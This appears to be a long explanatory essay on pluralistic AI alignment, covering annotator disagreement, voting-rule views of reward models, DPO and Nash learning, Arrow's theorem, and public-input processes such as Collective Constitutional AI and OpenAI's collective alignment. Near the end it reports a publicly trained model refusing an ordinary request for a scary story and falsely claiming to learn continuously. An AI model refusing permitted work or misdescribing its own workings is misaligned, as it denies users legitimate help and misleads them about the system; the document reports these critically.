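In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) kept the answers the same and varied whose ratings they used and how they processed them, whereas the training experiments on PRISM's prompts varied the answers and kept the same judge. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 answers all concerned gender and came from a model without safety training. To vary the views in these answers, they sometimes told the model to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, or to focus on promoting equality.

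Groups gave somewhat different ratings. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. These percentages compare odds, not the ratings themselves. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot. Within each group, agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

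The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized models, mostly with DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of their answers from 0 to 1. They changed one choice at a time:

| Choice | Comparison | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Women's ratings or men's | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 |
| Disagreement | All ratings or the majority's | 0.084 |
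| Disagreement | All ratings or only unanimous ones | 0.203 |
| Training method | DPO or a form of reinforcement learning | 0.139 |

In each row, the first option led to less toxic answers. Of the three choices about data, how disagreement was handled mattered most. Using every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models, while using the majority's rating lowered it by 0.158, a difference the researchers describe as a 53% greater reduction.

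Part of that advantage may come from the amount of data. If the developer keeps every rating, an answer with three ratings becomes three training examples, whereas a majority vote leaves only one. Requiring unanimity leaves fewer than 300 of the 1,761 answers, because people disagreed about roughly 85% of them. However, averaging also produces one label per answer, and it lowered toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating. This suggests that a majority vote loses useful information as well as examples. If two people rate an answer 5 for toxicity and one rates it 1, the majority label is 5, while the average rounds to 4 and so partly reflects the third rating.

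The result for rating scales needs a similar caution, because everyone rated on five points and the researchers merged the categories afterwards, dropping neutral ratings to make the two-point version. The experiment therefore measures what a developer loses by simplifying ratings after collecting them. People who saw only two options might have answered differently.

Changing the annotators had the smallest effect, and for emotional awareness that effect is also the hardest to interpret. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives' ratings. But GPT-4o-mini judged which answers were emotionally aware. Black and White participants rated the same answers differently, so they may have different ideas of what emotional awareness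 is. If so, the test would favour the group whose idea is closer to GPT-4o-mini's judgments. Those judgments matched two human experts' about 85% of the time on 50 answers, but this doesn't show that they match both groups' equally well. To find out whether a group's ratings produce a model that serves the group better, researchers would have to ask its members to compare the models.

In experiments by Ali and colleagues, keeping or averaging all the ratings reduced toxicity more than a majority vote did, on questions about gender and as scored by one model. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that including more perspectives makes models safer. The experiments also don't show that the outvoted participants' values had any more influence on what the models wrote. Even so, a developer who has already paid for several ratings of each answer has little reason to discard any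 of them before training.

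## Combining conflicting judgments into one training signal

In an interview with the political commentator Tucker Carlson, Sam Altman said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view (Fortune, 2025). A transcript shows that he was less sure than the phrase suggests (The Singju Post, 2025). Moments earlier he had said "I don't want to say average" and spoken of the collective moral view of ChatGPT's users. He added that the model should reflect the preferences of those users for now, and of humanity eventually. Carlson then asked about an AI that opposed gay marriage as strongly as most Africans do. Altman replied that users should be free to hold that view without the AI telling them they are wrong, which is closer to steerable pluralism than to averaging.

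Averaging requires numbers and weights, so a developer can't average moral arguments directly. The developer could instead average how satisfied people are with each answer, how often each answer wins a comparison, or how often a model should give each answer. The developer also has to decide whether to give weight only to ChatGPT's users or to everyone, and whether someone who chats all day should count for more than someone who logs in once a month.

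### Two groups and three answers

Suppose the residents of another city compare three answers to the question about car-free streets. Answer A argues for a broad expansion, B for an expansion with exemptions, and C for keeping the current access. Fifty-five percent of the residents rank the answers A, B, C. The other 45% rank them B, C, A, because they prefer the expansion with exemptions and would rather keep the current access than have the broad expansion.

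| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | 55% prefer A |
| A against C | 55% prefer A |
| B against C | 100% prefer B |

A has a majority against both of its rivals, but almost half the city puts it last. B is nobody's last choice.

### What a reward model averages

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If r(y) and r(z) are the scores of two answers, the predicted chance that a random annotator prefers y is

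σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training looks for the scores that minimise

L(r) = − Σ P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where P(y ≻ z) is the share of people who prefer y to z, and the sum covers every pair in both directions. If the developer had only A and B, the best scores would put A ahead by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With all three answers in the data, the best scores put B ahead of A by 0.53.

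The reason is a result that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace back to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. A reward model with unlimited data and complete freedom to score each answer ranks the answers by their Borda scores. (Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the voting rule in eighteenth-century France.) An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn alternative:

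- A: (0.55 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.55
- B: (0.45 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.725
- C: (0.45 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.225

The proof is short. At the minimum of L, a tiny change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged, so for every answer y

Σ [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)] = 0, summing over the other answers z

The fitted scores therefore predict each answer's average win rate exactly. If we count each answer's comparison with itself as half a win, every total rises by the same amount, so the order doesn't change. An answer with score t then has an average win rate of f(t), the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all the answers z. Because f is the same for every answer and rises with t, an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score.

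The averages are exact, but the predictions for individual pairs can be wrong. In this city, the best scores are about 0.15 for A, 0.68 for B and −0.84 for C. These scores imply that 37% of residents prefer A to B, but 55% actually do.

So a reward model computes a kind of weighted average of each answer's wins across annotators and opposing answers. The weights depend on how many comparisons each annotator made and how often each answer appeared as an opponent, and few developers choose either with a theory of fairness in mind. Halpern and colleagues describe the effect as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. Critics of Borda's rule object that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others reject.

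The result can reverse if the developer replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, as many do. The reward model then ranks answers by how many of these majority votes they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. Answer A wins two and answer B wins one, so A comes first.

Changing the loss can have the same effect. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) introduces one loss that approximates the Copeland rule and another that approximates the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. Here that ranking is A, B, C, which contradicts 90 comparisons for every 100 residents, while B, A, C contradicts 100. An engineer who changes the loss to make training more stable may therefore also change which residents' preferences prevail.

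### Who loses under each rule

We can compare the rules by giving each resident 2 points when the model produces their first choice, 1 point for their second and 0 for their last.

| Rule | Answer the model gives | Points for each of the 55% | Points for each of the 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score | B | 1 | 2 |
| Majority rule | A | 2 | 0 |
| Maximal lottery | A | 2 | 0 |
| Maximin over the two groups | B | 1 | 2 |
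| Proportional shares | A 55% of the time, B 45% | 1.55 | 0.90 |

Majority rule is fair in the sense that every vote between two answers counts the same, and more residents want A than B. But the 45% always get their last choice. In an election, they could hope to win next time, while a model trained this way gives the same answer until somebody retrains it.

Majority rule can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose a third of residents rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, and it can occur even when every resident's preferences are consistent. A reward model can't represent it. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that each of these majorities requires a score difference of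 log 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would add up to 2.08, but score differences around any cycle must add up to zero.

A maximal lottery avoids breaking the cycle arbitrarily by choosing a distribution over answers. A distribution p qualifies if an answer drawn from it does at least as well, on average, as an answer drawn from any other distribution q:

Σ p(y) q(z) [P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y)] ≥ 0 for every q

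In the cycle, p gives each answer a third of the time. If one answer beats all the others, p gives that answer every time, so the city with two groups gets only A.

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to training. It skips the reward scores and looks for a model π whose answers hold up best against those of any rival model π′:

max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

In practice the model competes against earlier versions of itself. For one prompt with a fixed list of answers, and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the solution is the maximal lottery. Nash learning therefore handles cycles better than a reward model, but it does nothing for a minority that loses every comparison, however narrowly. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two nearly tied answers. Without the penalty, both reward learning and Nash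 learning always give the answer that is slightly ahead, so a tiny shift in opinion reverses the model's behaviour completely.

Maximin ranks answers by the score each gives the group it serves worst. A gives the 45% 0 points and C gives the 55% 0, while B gives both groups at least 1, so B wins. The larger group doesn't get its first choice, because that answer is the smaller group's last choice. If the model can vary its answers, giving A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time is better than always giving B, because both groups then average 1.33 points.

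*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) was an early attempt to train language models to maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group of annotators. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training with a reward model.) Like related methods, it fits separate reward models to different groups. Kim and colleagues object that such methods generally require knowing which group each annotator belongs to.

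Maximin is also most sensitive to how the groups are drawn. If a group of 1% who rank the answers C, A, B is added, B also leaves somebody with 0 points. All three answers then tie and the rule can't choose between them, although nearly everyone's preferences are unchanged. The points are questionable too, because they assume that the step from first to second choice matters equally to everyone.

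Under proportional shares, the model gives each answer in proportion to how many residents rank it first, as if it drew a resident at random and gave that person's favourite. Every group has some influence, which grows smoothly with its size. But residents often get an answer they dislike when an acceptable one was available. The 45% get their last choice more than half the time, and the average resident earns 1.26 points, compared with 1.45 if the model always gave B.

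Comparisons between pairs of answers also don't always reveal what share of people rank each answer first. Suppose half of one city ranks the answers A, B, C and half C, B, A, while half of another ranks them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every comparison splits 50/50 in both cities, but the first city is divided between A and C as its top choice, and the second between B and C. No method that uses only these percentages can produce the right shares for both cities.

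Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares are compatible with the data and train towards a distribution close to them. An answer's share of first choices can't exceed its lowest percentage of the vote in any comparison, since everyone who ranks it first votes for it every time. In the city with two groups, this limits A to 55%, B to 45% and C to 0%. These limits add up to 100%, so here the comparisons determine the shares. In the cities where every comparison splits evenly, the limit is 50% for each answer, which leaves a wide range of possible shares.

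Kim and colleagues also show that their method limits what a group can gain by lying. They require that no group short of the whole population can make the model give that group's favourite answer every time. Borda's rule and maximal lotteries both fail this requirement. Under Borda's rule, if the 55% claim to rank the answers A, C, B, B's score falls to 0.45, C's rises to 0.50, and A wins with 0.55. A developer who prefers an answer with majority support can adjust a setting in Kim and colleagues' method that trades proportionality against always choosing the answer that beats all others.

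### Nine versions of one answer

Borda scores depend on which opponents an answer meets. Suppose the developer collects eleven answers, of which nine are near-identical versions of B that differ by a synonym or the order of two sentences. Residents split evenly between any two of these versions. Each version meets A, C and eight copies of itself, so its score is

(0.45 + 1.00 + 8 × 0.50) / 10 = 0.545

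A still wins 55% of the time against every opponent, so its score stays at 0.55, and it now comes first even though no resident has changed their mind. With eight versions of B, the two would tie.

In the reward model, B's lead of 0.53 over A becomes a deficit of about 0.02. A deficit this small would hardly move the model towards A. The bigger effect is that training no longer favours B, as it would have if the developer had collected a single copy.

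Repeated runs of one model tend to produce similar answers, so large numbers of copies are likely, and how many there are depends on the model rather than on anyone's preferences. Exact duplicates are easy to delete, but near-duplicates are harder to define and find. Someone could also add them deliberately to influence the result.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard reward learning is not robust to near-duplicates, and they proposed a remedy. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. An answer's weight w(y) is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate, so answers in a crowded area get little weight. In the training loss, each comparison then counts in proportion to the weights of both answers:

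− Σ w(y) w(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))

together with a small penalty on large scores. Suppose A, C and the nine versions of B taken together each cover a third of the space. Each version of B then has a weight of 1/27. Weighting the opponents in this way gives each version a score of 0.656 against 0.55 for A, and B leads again. In a small test on one prompt, with language models in place of annotators, adding near-duplicates changed the standard reward model significantly more than the weighted one.

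The remedy relies on similar texts having similar appeal. "Exempt disabled drivers" and "exempt all drivers" describe very different policies, but a map of texts might place them close together because they differ by only one word. Halpern and colleagues note that the developer no longer has to find duplicates but must instead define when two answers count as close. Maximal lotteries handle exact copies without weights, but even nearly perfect copies can alter the result.

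### A reward model that contradicts everyone

Everybody in the city prefers B to C, so any sensible rule should rank B above C, as Borda's rule does. A real reward model may not, because it can't score each answer independently. It computes every score from features of the text, using the same parameters.

An extreme case shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a reward model scores each answer by multiplying its length by one adjustable number. A has 300 words, B has 100 and C has 110. A is much longer than B and C and wins 55% of its comparisons with them, so training makes the number positive, which rewards length. B and C differ by only ten words, so ranking them in the wrong order adds little to the total loss. The best fit gives scores of 0.23 to A, 0.084 to C and 0.076 to B, which puts C ahead of B although every resident prefers B. A negative number would rank B above C, but it would fit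 the other comparisons worse.

The problem can also occur with more than one feature, and real reward models use thousands. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 theorem about reward models that add up weighted features and are trained with the usual loss or many alternatives. For every such loss, there is some set of answers and annotators for which the trained model ranks one answer above another that every annotator prefers. Later work extended this result to richer reward models. The theorem shows that this failure is possible but not how often it happens, and perfect unanimity is rare. The failure still matters because even the simplest voting rules never reverse a unanimous preference.

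A more detailed representation would let the length-only model distinguish answers by their content. But Dong and colleagues show that extra detail can also increase error when people disagree. They split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from treating different answers as the same, and it shrinks as the representation becomes more detailed. The other comes from disagreements that no set of scores can fit, such as Condorcet cycles, and more detail can expose more of these. In tests on made-up data and three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at a medium level of detail. A developer who sees the error rise might blame noisy labels when the added detail has exposed a conflict between people.

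### How strongly people feel

None of these rules accounts for how much people care. The same rankings in the city could reflect very different strengths of feeling, as these invented satisfaction ratings from 0 to 10 show.

| | The 55% rate A, B, C | The 45% rate A, B, C | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 55% barely mind getting B | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 8 | 5.5 | 9.45 |
| The 45% barely mind getting A | 10, 1, 0 | 8, 10, 9 | 9.1 | 5.05 |

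Someone who wants the highest average satisfaction should choose B in the first case and A in the second. But residents who always pick the answer they like better would give the same comparisons in both cases.

People whose choices vary reveal a little more about the strength of their preferences, because they pick each answer some of the time when they rate the two similarly. Even so, Procaccia and colleagues proved that with just two annotators, two answers and unlimited comparisons, no algorithm can recover the average reward for every possible pair of annotators if it can't tell who made which choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose reward for A is 10 points higher than for B picks A more than 99.99% of the time. With a 20-point difference, they would still pick A almost every time, so the data can't separate a firm preference from an overwhelming one.

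Researchers measure the possible damage with a ratio called distortion. It is the highest average satisfaction any model could achieve divided by the average satisfaction the trained model achieves, in the worst case that fits the data. Halpern and colleagues report results that depend on η, which describes how reliably people pick the answer they like better. When each annotator makes one comparison and η is large, no rule can guarantee a distortion much below η/2. Nash learning achieves this limit, while reward learning without a penalty for moving away from the starting model has a worst-case distortion of at least about η. This is an argument for Nash learning if average satisfaction is the right goal, but it applies only to worst cases.

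Someone who cares about equality needs to know even more. Suppose one answer gives everybody a satisfaction of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's satisfaction instead of adding it, ranks the first answer higher, by 2 × 2 = 4 to 3 × 1 = 3. To apply it, a developer has to distinguish a group of indifferent people from one split into two firm camps. Neither a soft label nor one comparison per person provides enough information to do this.

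Asking each person the same question again helps distinguish indifferent people, who will repeat their first choice about half the time, from committed people, who will nearly always repeat it. Halpern and colleagues survey more general results showing that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the whole mix of preferences in the population. The developer can then optimise average satisfaction, Nash welfare or the position of the worst-off group. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can also reveal much more than asking them to compare two, and the time someone takes to decide gives information about how strongly they feel.

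Annotators in large preference datasets already make far more than two comparisons each, so developers mainly need to keep each person's choices separate.

### The influence of the starting model

Developers usually penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, so the result depends on what the model was likely to write before training as well as on the annotators' preferences. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) treats the starting model as part of the voting rule. DPO, like standard reward training, multiplies an answer's starting odds against another by e^(βΔ), where Δ is its lead in Bradley–Terry score. The usual DPO setting of 0.1 corresponds to a β of 10, so B's lead of 0.53 multiplies its odds against A by about 200. But if the starting model wrote A a thousand times as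 often as B, the trained model will still give A 83% of the time, although B has the higher Borda score. Gaps of that size are realistic for complete answers. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave one of four candidate answers a probability of 96% and another less than one in a billion.

Holliday and colleagues tested both methods against conditions that one might expect a reasonable rule to meet. One condition is that moving an answer up in someone's ranking should never make the model give it less often. DPO always meets this condition, but Nash learning meets it only if the penalty for moving away from the starting model is large enough. For complete rankings, the penalty has to be at least 0.125, but the researchers who introduced Nash learning reported results at 0.008. In one case built from real rankings, the answer's probability fell from 59% to 45% when a single person moved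 it up.

Another condition is that adding an annotator who ranks an answer first shouldn't make that answer less likely. Borda's rule meets this condition, but DPO and Nash learning can violate it at any penalty strength. In one DPO example, adding such an annotator cut the answer's probability from 87% to 27%. This can happen because the new annotator also ranks the other answers, which may raise the score of one of them by more than the score of the answer ranked first. DPO is therefore less like Borda's rule than the theorem about reward models suggests.

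With Nash learning, the order of training can matter too. Holliday and colleagues split one set of annotators into two groups and calculated the effect of training on one group's rankings and then the other's. The final model gave one answer almost every time, but a different answer almost every time when they reversed the order. DPO produces the same result in either order. Developers often train in several stages, so a group's influence under Nash learning could depend on when its data is used.

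These cases come from CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 sets of rankings, each covering four answers and about 17 people. In most sets, adding or moving one person's ranking caused no problem, often because one person couldn't change the result noticeably. Of the sets where one person could, DPO at its usual setting violated the condition about new annotators in 14% to 20%, depending on the starting model. The effect of training order was more common. With a small penalty, training order affected Nash learning in at least 18% of all sets, and often changed the final probabilities a great deal. When the researchers assumed a starting model that favoured no answer, DPO's violations became negligible, which suggests that lopsided starting models cause most of the problems in practice.

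### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Every rule so far has had an awkward result, and people often cite a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to explain why. An and colleagues, for example, say it implies that no rule can satisfy all desirable conditions at once. The theorem itself is more specific. It concerns rules that turn the rankings of two or more people, over at least three answers, into one collective ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

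- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
- *Unanimity.* If everyone prefers one answer to another, so does the collective ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The collective order of two answers depends only on how people rank those two against each other.
- *No dictator.* There is no single person whose preferences always prevail.

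Majority rule fails the unrestricted domain condition because it can produce cycles. Training on only one annotator's rankings violates the non-dictatorship condition but meets the other three.

Borda's rule violates independence. In the city with two groups, B beats A when C is among the candidates. If the developer deletes C, which nobody ranks first, A beats B by 55% to 45%. Defenders of the rule can reply that C provides useful evidence, because the 45% rank A below even C, which suggests that they dislike A more than the 55% dislike B. That is plausible when the alternatives cover the realistic options, but much less so when they are just the answers a model happened to write, since an extra bad answer can then change which of two good ones wins.

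When a reward model reverses a unanimous preference, the failure comes from the way it scores text. Arrow's theorem doesn't make that failure unavoidable, since Borda's rule and many others respect unanimity. The theorem also doesn't apply to rules that use information beyond rankings, such as satisfaction ratings. Anyone who uses ratings has to assume that one person's 8 means roughly the same as another's.

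Despite the theorem, some populations' preferences can be combined consistently. The three answers in the city lie on a line from the most change to the least, and everyone prefers answers nearer to their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority rule can't produce cycles when preferences have this form. Many moral questions don't fit on one line, but a developer can check whether the rankings produce cycles instead of assuming that they do.

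Finally, the theorem is about producing a single ranking, which a developer may not need. Proportional shares and maximal lotteries produce distributions instead, though other theorems limit what random rules can achieve. Halpern and colleagues also describe a method that fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed percentages. For this city, two models would be enough, with weights of 55% and 45%. The developer could use them for Overton, steerable or distributional answers.

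## Agreeing on principles and turning them into data

Reward models and majority votes combine people's judgments of particular answers. A developer can instead ask people to agree on general principles, such as "the AI should be honest", and have a model use those principles to write or label the training data. One principle can then shape thousands of examples that no person has judged. People may also agree on principles more easily than on answers, because they can support the same principle for different reasons, as in an overlapping consensus. But a person or a model still has to decide what the principle requires in each case.

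### Collective Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method for training models on written principles. A model writes two responses to a prompt, and a model then picks the one that better fits a principle from a list called the constitution. Many such choices make up a preference dataset, with a model replacing human annotators. Anthropic wrote its original constitution itself, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, in 2023 to create a constitution from public input.

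The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. The survey company's tools did not allow them to include race. They also screened out people who hadn't recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and propose their own. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, 275 were left.

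To choose among these, the researchers first grouped people by how they voted. Software placed participants with similar votes close together on a map and divided them into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement s then received a score for group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s), multiplied over all opinion groups g

Here P(agree | g, s) is the estimated chance that a random member of group g agrees with statement s. In a hypothetical example, 80% of the larger group and 25% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 61% of all participants then support it, so majority rule would adopt it, but its score is 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81.

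No particular score shows that people agree enough, so Huang and colleagues counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. This put the cut-off at 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction for comparing responses, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles. About half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's version, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

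The researchers then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who compared them found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public's constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a test of social bias. It was also more likely to answer contentious questions that have a factual answer. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to take a view.

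The public's model matched Americans' answers to political opinion surveys less well than the other model did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion. People may want an impartial chatbot rather than one that shares their politics, so a model that follows the public's principles can be worse at reproducing the public's opinions.

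Only the constitutions differed, so they probably caused these changes. But as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, none of the tests measured whether the model followed any particular principle. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on how to write and evaluate constitutions, also describes this as an open question.

### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

OpenAI started from particular answers and worked towards principles. Its Model Spec is a public document about how its models should behave, and the company uses it as a shared framework for training and evaluation, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI reported that about 1,000 people in 19 countries helped it revise the document. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

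Without reading the Spec, each participant saw five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different things, ranked four responses to each, and explained the ranking. Three of the responses represented different realistic opinions about how to answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. OpenAI then had a reasoning model read the Spec and rank the same responses. Participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

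The 80% figure only partly measures support for the Spec. The reasoning model had already learned from data about human preferences, and OpenAI concedes that this probably affected how the model read the Spec. The model might have agreed with participants nearly as often without the Spec, but OpenAI reports no comparison that would test this.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed edits, and kept those that brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the participants' reasons and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the reasons supported each change. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated approach missed. However, the researcher-led approach can't scale to a million people, because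 a researcher can't read that many reasons.

Some of the resulting proposals were to clarify wording that people could misread, and others were to change a principle. OpenAI accepted some for the next version of the Spec, postponed some, and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It was less willing to change the rules that take priority over others. Its staff also considered risks that the participants had no reason to think about, such as whether a permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that the public only advised OpenAI, which made the final decisions.

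### The Habermas Machine

Polis participants vote on each other's statements but don't discuss them. A third procedure helps a small group write a statement together. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of communication inspired it. Each member of a group writes down an opinion on a question. The system drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse, the members criticise the draft, and the system revises it. The researchers used a reward model and several rounds of human data to train the system to write statements that would get high approval ratings from the group.

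The study had 5,734 participants. Small groups in the United Kingdom discussed subjects such as Brexit, immigration, the minimum wage and universal childcare. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, whereas sharing opinions alone did not reduce division. Tessler and colleagues also report that the revised statements gave prominence to dissenting views instead of just reflecting the majority's.

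A developer could use such statements as principles, although this experiment didn't train a chatbot on them. The experiment provides stronger evidence that AI can draft statements people approve of than that those people agree. A system that learns to maximise approval can succeed by finding a position that people share or by choosing words that each side can read in its own way. High ratings for clarity are evidence against ambiguous wording but don't rule it out, because a clear sentence can still leave hard cases unresolved. Participants' views did converge, which suggests that more than the wording changed. A commentary in *Communications of the ACM* accepts the findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic discussion depends.

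### Agents that deliberate on people's behalf

The Habermas Machine needs people to be available for every group discussion. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested having AI agents take their place. Each agent interviews a person and then represents them in a discussion with other people's agents. After each round, another model revises a draft policy.

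The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions with agents that represented invented people. Each group had to write rules for swarms of cooperating AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. On a five-point scale for how well a policy represented their perspective, the invented people gave their own group's policy an average of 4.65 and another group's policy 3.97, although nobody had consulted them about the second one. They found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy in 90% of cases and in the other group's policy in 69%.

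The researchers then replaced the rules with budgets to find out whether disagreement remained. Groups had to divide 100% of a budget among four priorities, so more money for one meant less for another, and outcomes varied more. Models played all the people and tend to agree readily, so real groups might have argued about the rules too. But the change shows how easily a written policy can satisfy everyone if it doesn't have to rank their priorities.

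The researchers also used the budgets to measure each agent's influence. They calculated the total variation distance between the budget a person wanted and the one the group adopted, then subtracted it from 100 to get a similarity score. If a person wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settled on four equal shares, the distance is 20 and the similarity is 80. In nearly 6,000 discussions, agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, to be less cooperative, or to state their person's preferences in numbers. Speaking later also increased their influence. Instructions to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

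A second set of 6,000 discussions, in which all the agents used Google's Gemini models, shows the size of these effects. The average similarity between a person's budget and their group's was 75.0 points, compared with 68.8 for a group they had no part in, so being represented added about six points. Every extra ten words per message added 0.36 points. At that rate, an agent that writes 100 words per message instead of five gains about 3.4 points, more than half the gain from being represented. Moving from the most to the least cooperative setting adds about three points.

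An agent's influence also depended on the model it used. Of the agents in the first set, which used five models, those using Claude Opus 5 did best and those using Mistral Large did worst. A public process that let people bring their own agents could therefore favour those who could afford a better model or knew how to instruct it. Rules about message length would partly address this.

The researchers then recruited 746 Americans to try three ways of setting a budget. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that represented invented people. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place in such a discussion. In the third, a single model interviewed them, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget alone. When comparing the three on a scale from 1 to 10, participants gave an average of 7.6 to taking part directly, 6.9 to being represented by an agent and 6.1 to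 the single model.

Anthis and colleagues report that the agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure corresponds to a questionnaire that people completed after each process. The reported effect sizes imply lower figures for the other two measures of satisfaction, about 58% when people compared all three processes and 40% in ratings they gave along the way.

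These numbers measure how the process felt to the one real participant in each discussion. The other parties were invented, so nobody could report that an agent had treated a real neighbour unfairly. People who took part directly were also talking to machines. When the researchers asked people to compare agents with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly. Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". People with less cooperative agents were more in favour of being represented by one. This complicates the design of such a system, because if everyone chooses a stubborn agent, the discussion may become a contest of persistence. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

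### What agreement on wording leaves open

The public constitution contains the principle "Choose the response that most respects human autonomy" and another that favours whichever response is least likely to hurt the user or other people. Most people could accept both. But suppose an adult asks for help planning a ten-day fast. Some people who accepted both principles will want the model to help, and others will want it to refuse. The constitution doesn't rank its principles, so the model that labels the data determines which response is preferred, and the data doesn't show the participants' disagreement. Huang and colleagues recognise that people may agree on a principle but not on how to implement it, and that conflicts between principles need much more human input.

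Two of their examples show how far the application of a principle can depart from what people probably meant by it. One of the public's principles was "Choose the response that is least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused and the other model wrote one. Participants may have been thinking of a menacing AI, not ghost stories. Another principle favoured responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked each model whether it could learn new things, the public's model replied enthusiastically that it was continuously learning, which gives a misleading impression of how such a model works. The other model replied that its knowledge was fixed by its training. The researchers chose these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

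OpenAI's approach reduces this problem because participants judged actual responses, but many rules can fit the same rankings. People who prefer a blunt answer about one conspiracy theory may favour bluntness about all false claims or only about dangerous ones. OpenAI didn't show participants its proposed rules, so it can't be sure it chose the one they meant.

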